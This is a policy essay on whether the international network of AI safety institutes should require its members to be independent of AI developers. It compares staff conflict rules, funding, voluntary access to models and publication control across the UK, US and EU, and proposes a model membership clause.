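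Audit regulators also hire from the firms they inspect, and IFIAR does not object. A reviewer would need to know whether former employees test their old company's models, whether they still own its shares, and whether they can return to work there. Shares are a bigger problem in AI than in auditing because AI companies often pay staff partly in stock, which can keep gaining value for years after they leave.

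The British government's treatment of Ian Hogarth shows how a strict rule on shares can work. He held investments in four companies in the institute's field, including Anthropic. He sold his shares in three and arranged to make no personal gain from the fourth, Stability AI. According to the UK government's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, he sold the shares at their value on the date he became chair, in June 2023. If a holding had risen from £100,000 on that date to £500,000 by the time he sold it, he would still have received only £100,000. He therefore had no financial reason to delay the sale or help the companies in the meantime.

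Hogarth also agreed not to pass on confidential information and to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had an interest. He could continue at Plural, but he has to keep out of its decisions about companies directly within the institute's field and may not have a direct economic interest in them, except for small passive holdings through a collective fund. He declared other investments to the ministry's top civil servant, who accepted that they were outside the institute's field. The public register does not name these companies, so outsiders cannot check that judgement.

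These terms apply to only one man. Ministerial appointees have to declare their own interests and those of close relatives. In one declaration, the UK government records that an appointee's relative had been on secondment to the ministry from a non-profit research organisation. There does not seem to be a published conflict-of-interest rule for the institute's staff as a whole. As civil servants, they come under general government rules, and some need permission before taking an outside job after they leave. Those rules may work well, but a foreign reviewer would need to know how often the institute has taken someone off a test because of a past employer.

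American federal employees generally may not work on matters in which they have a financial interest, and breaking this rule can be a crime. It is harder to tell from outside whether the US center also restricts work on a former employer's models after someone has sold their shares. The removal of Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, is a poor guide because some officials attributed it to the administration's feud with the company, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. A government can use a past job as a reason to remove someone it dislikes, but a fixed cooling-off period would at least treat former employees of every developer alike.

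### The EU's rules for outside experts

The clearest conflict rules in the three jurisdictions apply to a scientific panel of 60 outside experts rather than to the AI Office's staff. The panel advises the office and national authorities on the EU's AI Act. It can warn the office about dangerous models, and the Commission can appoint its members to evaluate such models. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the Commission announced the members on 1 June 2026. Most work at universities.

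The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars panel members from working for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models during their two-year term. They also may not have a contract with a provider if the contract "could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity". That condition presumably allows a professor to pay for a chatbot subscription. The rule is less clear when a company has a research contract with her university but not with her personally.

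Members must declare any other interest that might compromise them or appear to, including relevant facts about close relatives. The declarations are public, and members must update them when their circumstances change. The AI Office can dismiss members who break the rules. A member with shares in a developer must declare them, but the regulation does not ban such holdings outright. The secretariat must manage any conflict, and the Commission takes conflicts into account when it assigns work.

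The regulation does not require a cooling-off period. An expert could leave a developer on Friday and join the panel on Monday, as long as she declared any remaining interest. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists Miles Brundage, who left OpenAI in 2024, as a member. His appointment would satisfy a one-year cooling-off period but not a two-year one.

LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025) notes that the Commission's draft required experts to have no conflict of interest at all, and that the final version narrowed this to independence from providers. The narrower rule is easier to apply, because reviewers can check employment records instead of debating what counts as a conflict. It also leaves more experts to choose from. But it relies on experts to declare lesser ties honestly and on the AI Office to judge them.

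The panel would do well on a test of staff independence, but its members only advise the AI Office, so the panel's rules cannot be used to judge the office's own staff. Those employees come under the EU's general staff rules, which require officials to tell their institution about new jobs they take within two years of leaving. A reviewer would still have to find out how the office assigns people who came from developers.

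### Access that a developer can end

The British and American bodies need a developer's cooperation to test its model before release. The US center has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since August 2024. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reports that the center later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 the center added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI.

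By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often provide versions with reduced or no safeguards. These versions matter because the released model may refuse to help with a cyberattack, which hides how much it could help if someone got around the refusal. NIST did not explain how either side could end an agreement or whether a developer could object to publication of the results. Transformer noted that nobody at the companies is legally required to listen to the center.

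The British agreements are voluntary as well. In September 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from the institute, the first time the company had left it out of testing before a release. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, the institute did test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

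The White House reportedly asked developers to withhold new models, which means that a foreign government could also interrupt the institute's work, even when the developers want to cooperate. By October the institute was testing the latest models again, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, warned that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

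The British government has not so far tried to replace these agreements with a legal duty. 10 Downing Street published *We need to draw a line in the sand* after the prime minister, Andy Burnham, spoke to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. In it, the government asked companies to be transparent and offered the institute's help with independent evaluation, which developers could decline.

The scientific panel can indirectly use the European Commission's power to demand information from developers. A member working on a particular task needs the support of a third of the panel, or 20 of its 60 members, to request information. If the AI Office finds the request necessary and proportionate, the Commission sends it to the developer. This process is slow, but the Commission does not need the developer's consent to make the request.

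Legal power does not guarantee early access. The AI Office is outside the United States, so if Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5.1 was accurate, the office did not have the model at release either. The EU passes the test on access because its law gives it a remedy that Britain lacks, but there is not yet enough public evidence to tell how well that remedy works.

Institutes can avoid the problem by testing open models, which anyone can download. The British institute found that recent open models from the Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek were about as good at cyber tasks as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. A tester with no agreements could therefore learn roughly what the best closed models can do, a few months late. But she would need access to a particular closed model to test whether its safeguards work.

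### Who decides what the public learns

In June 2026 the White House told the US center to stop publishing its assessments of models while officials implemented a new executive order. The White House also had the center take down the announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Hindustan Times. ABC News reported in November that the center had stopped publishing its research. Politicians made the decision to stop, so it is not evidence of industry control, but it would still benefit a developer whose model tested poorly.

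The center's earlier publications are only a limited guide to its independence. NDTV mentions the center's assessments of two Chinese open models, which compete with American companies' products. A harsh report on a foreign rival would not show that the center was willing to criticise OpenAI or Google. NIST also describes the center as the industry's main point of contact in government. The center could help companies and still test them honestly, but a reviewer would want to know which job takes priority when the two conflict.

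Some of the British institute's findings reach the public through the developers. Transformer points out that OpenAI and Anthropic, in the safety documents for their models, listed several weaknesses that the institute had found and none from the US center. That suggests the British testers are good at their work, but each company decides what goes into its own document, so the published list may not include everything the institute reported.

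### Do these ties help testing or weaken it?

Former employees of developers know how the companies build and train models, and there are few other places to learn this. The US center is an example of what they contribute. It is small, but Transformer reports that its technical staff is widely considered among the best in Washington. Without voluntary access, the British institute could not have tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release. A strict condition that banned both former employees and voluntary access would leave the network with independent institutes that knew much less about the most advanced models.

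The same ties give a developer ways to influence the results. A tester who hopes to return to the industry may be reluctant to antagonize it. Even a tester with no such plans may share her old colleagues' view of which risks are worth testing for, as researchers found with Canada's audit inspectors. An institute that wants early access to the next model also has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one. The developer doesn't need to make threats, because both sides know the agreement is voluntary. City AM's *UK backs global AI safety plan with AWS and Anthropic* reported that when the Alignment Project began, some researchers already doubted how much voluntary coalitions could achieve while private companies controlled access to the strongest systems.

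A tie to industry does not by itself show capture. Carpenter and Moss's definition requires proof such as a company getting an institute to soften, delay or avoid a test result, and no public evidence shows that this has happened.

There is some evidence that the British institute is independent. In November 2026 its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), gave a bleak assessment of the industry's progress on safety in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their view that current techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for much more capable systems. An institute that the companies controlled would be unlikely to say this. But a warning about every developer does not put any one of them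 at a disadvantage, and some of their own leaders have expressed similar fears. The weaknesses that the institute found in particular OpenAI and Anthropic models are better evidence, because those companies could have refused it access.

OpenAI had talked to administration officials about the importance of the US center keeping its power, according to Hindustan Times. The company may value competent testing, or it may prefer a civilian office that works with industry to security officials who could hold up a release, and it could easily have both motives.

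Relying on developers for access to their models is probably a more serious weakness than hiring their former employees. An institute can keep a former OpenAI employee off work on OpenAI's models and still use her knowledge on other developers' models, but it has no comparable way to protect itself from a developer that controls when the institute sees its next model.

### The other seven members

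None of the other seven members appears to have the power to compel a developer to give access, so all of them would fail on that point, except when they test open models. Their position on the other points is less certain. Information marked "not checked" in the table may well be public.

| Member | Governing body | Funding | Staff and conflict rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Pass, but untested: branch of a government department | Cannot be judged: budget not checked; helps fund the Alignment Project alongside developers | Cannot be judged: not checked |
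| Canada | Pass, but untested: part of government | Cannot be judged: budget not checked; helps fund the Alignment Project alongside developers | Cannot be judged: not checked |
| France | Pass, but untested: partnership of state bodies | Cannot be judged: not checked | Cannot be judged: not checked |
| Japan | Cannot be judged: host agency's leadership not checked | Cannot be judged: not checked | Cannot be judged: not checked |
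| Kenya | Cannot be judged: the network has not named a body | Cannot be judged: not checked | Cannot be judged: not checked |
| Singapore | Cannot be judged: host university's board not checked | Cannot be judged: not checked | Cannot be judged: not checked |
| South Korea | Cannot be judged: host research institute's board not checked | Cannot be judged: not checked | Cannot be judged: not checked |

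IFIAR's indicators might be most useful for Singapore and South Korea, whose institutes belong to research organisations rather than ministries. Such organisations often have a governing board, which may include company executives, and may accept research contracts from industry. A reviewer could count the board members from industry and check the accounts for money from developers, much as IFIAR's reviewers do for an audit regulator.

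## Could the AI network make independence a condition, and how would the rule be written?

The AI network could adopt an independence condition without amending a treaty, because only its ten members would have to agree. However, a rule that excluded members would probably not work yet, because the institutes it applied to would have to approve it, and they would lose little by being excluded. Members could publish their ties to industry much sooner. Peer review would become worthwhile if they started sharing confidential test results.

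### What others have proposed

Several think tanks published ideas about membership just before the network's first meeting in November 2024. Adan and colleagues suggested three tiers. Countries with an established institute would be voting core members, and countries at an early stage of work on AI safety would be non-voting associates. Companies, universities and international organisations could be observers. A country's tier would depend on its capacity, so an institute that relied on a developer's money could still be a core member.

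Adan and colleagues worried about capture and wanted to prevent it by limiting what companies could do in the network. Companies would join only the working groups that needed their expertise, and probably not one that set the network's priorities. To become an observer, a company might also have to keep the voluntary safety commitments that developers made at the White House and in Seoul. Institutes would have no equivalent condition of entry.

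CSIS proposed requiring applicants to show a minimum level of expertise and capacity, because members with little to contribute would make it harder to work together. It described the institutes as free from the financial self-interest that makes people doubt companies' own safety work, so it presumably saw no need to test for independence. *Safer together*, an article by the think tank The Future Society, called for clear membership criteria and a secretariat to manage admissions. It also warned of industry capture, but did not suggest what the criteria should be.

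*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes a trade-off between working closely with developers and being ready to hold them to account. It suggests the network might be a good place to address this trade-off, and that suggestion comes close to an argument for a membership rule.

Independence tests appear in proposals for other AI bodies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that a body overseeing private AI auditors have several sources of funding and significant board representation from outside both AI and auditing. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) outlines a body that would publish judgements on who really has control over advanced AI. Its independence test covers who can remove a member of the body and who pays them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that licensed organisations that would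 check AI systems against safety criteria will be open to capture if they are poorly designed.

None of these proposals would make independence from industry a condition of joining the AI network. The institutes do not seem to have published such a proposal either, though a less prominent one may exist.

### Three designs

| | Charter clause and vote | Questionnaire and peer review | Published disclosure |
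|---|---|---|---|
| Model | IFIAR | IOSCO's memorandum | The network's own reporting principles |
| What it would detect | Industry control of a board or budget | Weak rules on staff, shares and access to models | Payments, staff moves and terms of access, if members report them honestly |
| Who would check | Existing members, by vote | Small teams from other institutes | Parliaments, journalists, researchers and other members |
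| Main cost | A secretariat, and disputes over votes | Staff time and translation | Perhaps a few weeks of staff time per member |
| Result of failure | Refusal or suspension | A place on a list of members committed to reform | Embarrassment |

If the AI network copied IFIAR's clause word for word, it would detect very few ties to industry, because its members often have no board or fee income to examine. A useful clause would have to cover staff, shares and access to models.

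IFIAR's procedures would also require too many people for a network of ten members. Under the 2013 charter, the officers and advisory council involved in each application could together take up nine of the ten. IFIAR also had to set up an association under Swiss law to collect dues and pay for administration. When the AI network began, the British and American institutes did its secretarial work, according to Adan and colleagues. One or two permanent officials could probably handle the paperwork, but the members would have to agree on who would employ them.

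Under IOSCO's method, each institute would answer perhaps a dozen questions and attach its accounts, staff rules and agreements with developers. A team from three other institutes would check the answers. Unlike IOSCO's reviewers, the team would also ask how the institute applied its rules. For example, it would ask how many testers the institute had taken off a test in the past year because of where they used to work.

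The work would be manageable. If a team of three reviewed each of the ten members every three years, each member would need to supply one reviewer a year. If each reviewer spent ten working days on a review, the whole network would spend 100 days a year, a little less than half of one full-time job. In 2024 the more established institutes had about 20 to 30 staff each, according to CSIS, so they could spare someone for two weeks. Translation would add to the work. IOSCO's *MMoU Frequently Asked Questions* tells applicants to send their laws in English, French, Spanish or Portuguese, and a similar rule would burden the Japanese and South Korean institutes.

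Finding reviewers with no ties to the institute under review would be harder. CSIS noted that by 2024 Britain had a memorandum with the American institute and partnerships with Canada and France. The Canadian and Australian institutes also help fund the Alignment Project, which the British institute runs. If all such ties disqualified a reviewer, only the EU, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea could review the British institute, and Kenya has not named an institute. The network would probably have to accept reviewers who work with the institute and exclude only those with a financial tie to it.

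An institute that failed to meet the independence condition could join a list of members committed to reform. Securities regulators can stay on IOSCO's similar list for years because parliaments have to change the law. An institute inside a ministry could often change its conflict-of-interest rules by internal order, so a deadline of one year would be reasonable for most faults.

Under a disclosure rule, every member would fill in and publish the same form each year, and none would lose its seat because of its answers. Members could report who can remove their institute's head, who pays for its work, any gifts of computing time, where testers worked before and after their time at the institute, and any developer that had refused access. Members already support using templates for test reports, according to UK AISI, so they could easily add a line about who supplied the model and on what terms.

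Outsiders would do most of the checking, but they could not see a payment that an institute left off the form, or know that a tester privately hoped for a job at a developer. Some details would also have to stay secret. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute argued in a post for as much transparency as possible, except where details could help someone misuse a model, and the same exception would suit the form.

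### A model clause

The following clause is an illustration. No network has adopted it, and its figures are only starting points for negotiation.

1. "Industry" means (a) frontier developers; (b) investors that own at least 5 percent of a frontier developer or have a seat on its board; and (c) organisations that got more than a quarter of their income from (a) and (b) over the past three years. Governments are not part of industry, but a member must disclose any stake its government owns in a developer.
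2. A member pays its staff and running costs entirely from public money. It may accept money or support in kind from industry, such as computing credits, only for research by outside organisations. No single company may provide more than 20 percent of the funding for such a programme, and industry as a whole may provide no more than 40 percent. Access to a model for testing does not count as support.
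3. Nobody who worked for industry in the past two years may head a member or sit on its governing body. If a member has no governing body, this rule applies to the officials who approve its tests and publications.
4. Staff may not test a company's models within two years of working for that company. After testing a company's models, they may not work for it for one year. They must report any job offer from industry at once.
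5. A member may not use people on secondment from industry to test models, and may not second its own testers to industry.
6. Nobody who plans, runs or reports on tests may own shares or options in a frontier developer or an investor covered by paragraph 1, except through a diversified fund. Anyone who cannot sell a holding must give up any gain in its value after joining the member.
7. The member decides whether and when to publish its results. A developer has 30 days to request the removal of trade secrets or dangerous details, but it cannot veto publication. The member publishes the terms of its access agreements and names any developer that refuses or withdraws access.
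8. The other members re-test each member every three years, or sooner if its funding, leadership or rules change significantly. The member under review does not vote. If two-thirds of the others find a breach, it has one year to correct it. After that, it loses its vote and its access to confidential material until it complies.

The definition of industry includes cloud and chip companies that own a large part of a developer, so an institute could not avoid the rule by accepting computing credits from one of them. The threshold for other organisations leaves out those with minor ties. CSIS, for example, accepted Microsoft's money for its report on the network, but it would count as industry only if such money made up more than a quarter of its income. Without a threshold, many universities might count as industry, and institutes would have fewer outside experts to consult.

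The funding rule has to exempt access to models, because access to an unreleased model is valuable in itself. The 20 percent limit is low enough to affect existing arrangements, since OpenAI provided about 21 percent of the Alignment Project's funding. The ban on owning shares covers every developer because a tester with OpenAI shares could profit from a harsh report on Anthropic.

In a hypothetical case, a tester leaves a developer in January 2027 and joins an institute in March with shares she cannot sell. She gives up any gain in their value after March and stays away from her old employer's models until January 2029. In June 2028 she tests a rival's model, and in September the rival offers her a job. She has to report the offer and cannot start the job until June 2029.

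The rule on publication would be the hardest to negotiate. A developer that provides models voluntarily can insist on a veto over the results, and an institute that rejects the veto may get no model. Under the rule, the public would at least know which developer had refused to provide a model without a veto.

### Voting with ten members

In a network of only ten members, whether one member can block a decision under IFIAR's 90 percent rule depends, oddly, on whether everyone votes. If all ten vote on an applicant, one vote against does not block it, because nine out of ten is exactly 90 percent. But if the network is re-testing an existing member and that member stands aside, only nine vote, and one vote against is enough to block the decision, because eight out of nine is 88.9 percent. The same happens whenever one member abstains or stays away.

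A single vote among the nine can prevent a colleague's suspension if members are voting on whether to suspend it, but can block its confirmation if they are voting on whether to confirm it for another three years.

Making the accused member stand aside does not make suspension easier. The other nine must all vote in favour to reach 90 percent, whether the accused member stands aside or votes against its own suspension.

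If an eleventh member joined, ten would vote when one stood aside, and a single vote against would no longer block the decision. The model clause avoids these problems by requiring the votes of two-thirds of the other members, currently six out of nine. The EU also represents France. If the EU's AI Office stood aside too when France was under review, eight members would vote and a finding would still need six votes.

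### The founders' problem

The network's members would write the test and also have to pass it. If they decide by consensus, any member that expects to fail can veto the test or have it weakened. IFIAR largely avoided this problem because its founders were already independent audit regulators. IOSCO started its memorandum with the regulators that could already sign, then put growing pressure on the rest.

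Some of the published proposals would make the problem worse. CSIS wanted members that contributed more to have more say, and expected this to put the American and British institutes in charge. Adan and colleagues suggested giving the same two institutes permanent positions in a secretariat. Both institutes have a lot of experience in testing, but they also work closely with developers. They would have the most influence over an independence rule that could disadvantage them more than it would most other members.

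Governments' public positions differ too. In September 2026 the leaders of more than 20 countries called for mandatory testing and independent evaluation of advanced AI. According to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), they included the leaders of Australia, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, and the president of the European Commission. Those are five of the network's ten members, but Britain, France, Japan and the United States had not signed. A government can want independent tests of companies without wanting foreign officials to examine its own institute, but the five would find it awkward to oppose the idea in principle.

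The network could apply the condition to new members first. Germany may soon be a candidate. Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, reports that Germany's National Security Council decided in June to create an AI security institute, but much of the institute's mandate was still undecided. Germany could include rules on shares and secondments from the start, which would be easier than changing the terms of existing staff. But it could reasonably object to a condition that Britain and the United States had not had to meet, so any exemption for existing members would need an end date.

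Alternatively, a few members could adopt the clause among themselves and share confidential results only with one another. The network already seems to let members opt in to joint work, so this would not need the consent of all ten. Members could also ask an outside organisation to run the test. *Safer together* considers the OECD or the UN as a host for the network's secretariat, but warns that their procedures could be slow. OECD staff would have no institute of their own to protect, but seven of the network's ten members belong to the OECD and could pressure them.

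### Objections and replies

Most AI institutes are not regulators. In ISED's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, members describe their institutes as "technical organisations" and the network as a forum for their expertise. A condition designed for regulators could still suit them, because independence affects how far people can trust a test result, even when the tester has no power to act on it. Doctors, for example, want to know whether a manufacturer paid for a drug trial, even if a university ran it.

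So far, the network has mostly published guidance on methods, which other experts can judge on its merits. Independence would matter more if members accepted one another's test results, because one lenient institute could then give a model credibility in every other member's country. *Safer together* supports accepting results this way because it would save developers from repeated tests.

A strict rule might also deprive institutes of expertise, since developers employ many of the people who best understand the latest models. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) says that no other independent body has matched the British institute's access to unreleased models, and attributes this to the trust the institute has built with developers. The model clause lets institutes hire from developers and bars new testers only from testing their former employers' models. If an institute had 20 testers and eight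 had recently come from one company, the other 12 could still test that company's models.

In the longer term, governments could train more experts of their own. Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, warns that governments may come to depend on AI companies for the evidence needed to regulate those companies, and recommends building expertise in many connected institutions. An institute whose own staff had conflicts of interest could also borrow testers from another institute, though the developer might refuse to let foreign officials see its model.

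The most serious objection is that members could lose access to leading developers. Most of these are American, and the US government might respond to a suspension by asking them to stop working with other members' institutes. It reportedly made such a request about Britain in 2026, then reversed it. Suspension would not end any access by itself, because developers deal with each institute separately. Adan and colleagues advised against moving these arrangements to the network, partly because companies probably cooperate with the British and American governments under pressure that the network could not apply.

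The other members could take away the American vote and still let the center's testers attend technical meetings. But if the US government objected even to losing its vote, they would probably back down. A condition that depends on expelling the United States would therefore not be credible.

Members may also have little to lose by being suspended. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) claims that the United States has withdrawn from joint testing and calls the network's coordinating role "increasingly nominal". That seems a little too pessimistic, because the network has since published detailed guidance and still lists the United States as a member. But the guidance is public, so a suspended institute could still read it.

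Exclusion would matter more if members shared unpublished material. In *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, Thurnherr (2025) argues that the British and American institutes should share some kinds of information with the network, withhold others and decide on the rest case by case. Drawing on her work, Adan and colleagues considered it safe to share testing software, definitions of AI incidents and advice on setting up an institute. They thought test results were riskier, because companies might be less willing to cooperate if they knew that other governments would see the results.

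Test results would be especially useful to institutes that cannot get models themselves. An independence condition might make developers more willing to let institutes share those results, since developers have good reason to worry about foreign testers who own shares in a competitor or hope to work for one. The condition would then bring members a benefit as well as a penalty.

Finally, a ministry may be free of industry money and still promote the industry. NIST, the agency that houses the US center, has widened the aims of its AI consortium to include promoting the use of American AI. CSIS lists encouraging domestic innovation among the possible functions of AI institutes. A rule on shares or secondments would not reveal that an official had softened a report to protect exports.

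The network could require members to keep promotion and testing in separate teams, and bar the promotion team from seeing test results before publication. This would help a little, but both teams might still answer to the same minister. Requiring independence from government would address the problem more directly, but few governments would accept that for an office inside one of their own ministries. An independence condition like the one in the model clause would leave the problem mostly unsolved.

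### When each design would work

A charter clause with a vote would work if membership gave institutes something they could not get elsewhere, such as confidential test results or recognition of their tests abroad. The clause would need to depend mainly on facts other members could verify, and no single member should be able to decide a case. Members would also have to be willing to vote against a powerful member, and there is no evidence yet that they are.

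A questionnaire with peer review could work, and members would risk less, because an institute that failed would get time and advice instead of losing its place. But reviewers would have to see institutes' agreements with developers, which may be confidential, so governments and companies would both have to consent. Some members would also have to agree to be reviewed first. The review would be most useful as a condition for sharing test results, since institutes that wanted the results would have a reason to take part and the others could stay out.

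Disclosure would work only if members used the same form and someone outside the institutes read the answers. Parliamentary committees are probably the best readers, because they can call an institute's head to explain an answer. The network would also have to publish the names of members that did not return the form. Some governments might refuse to take part, and the US center may not be free to publish anything without the White House's approval. The other members could still go ahead, since an institute can publish its own accounts and staff rules without anyone else's vote.
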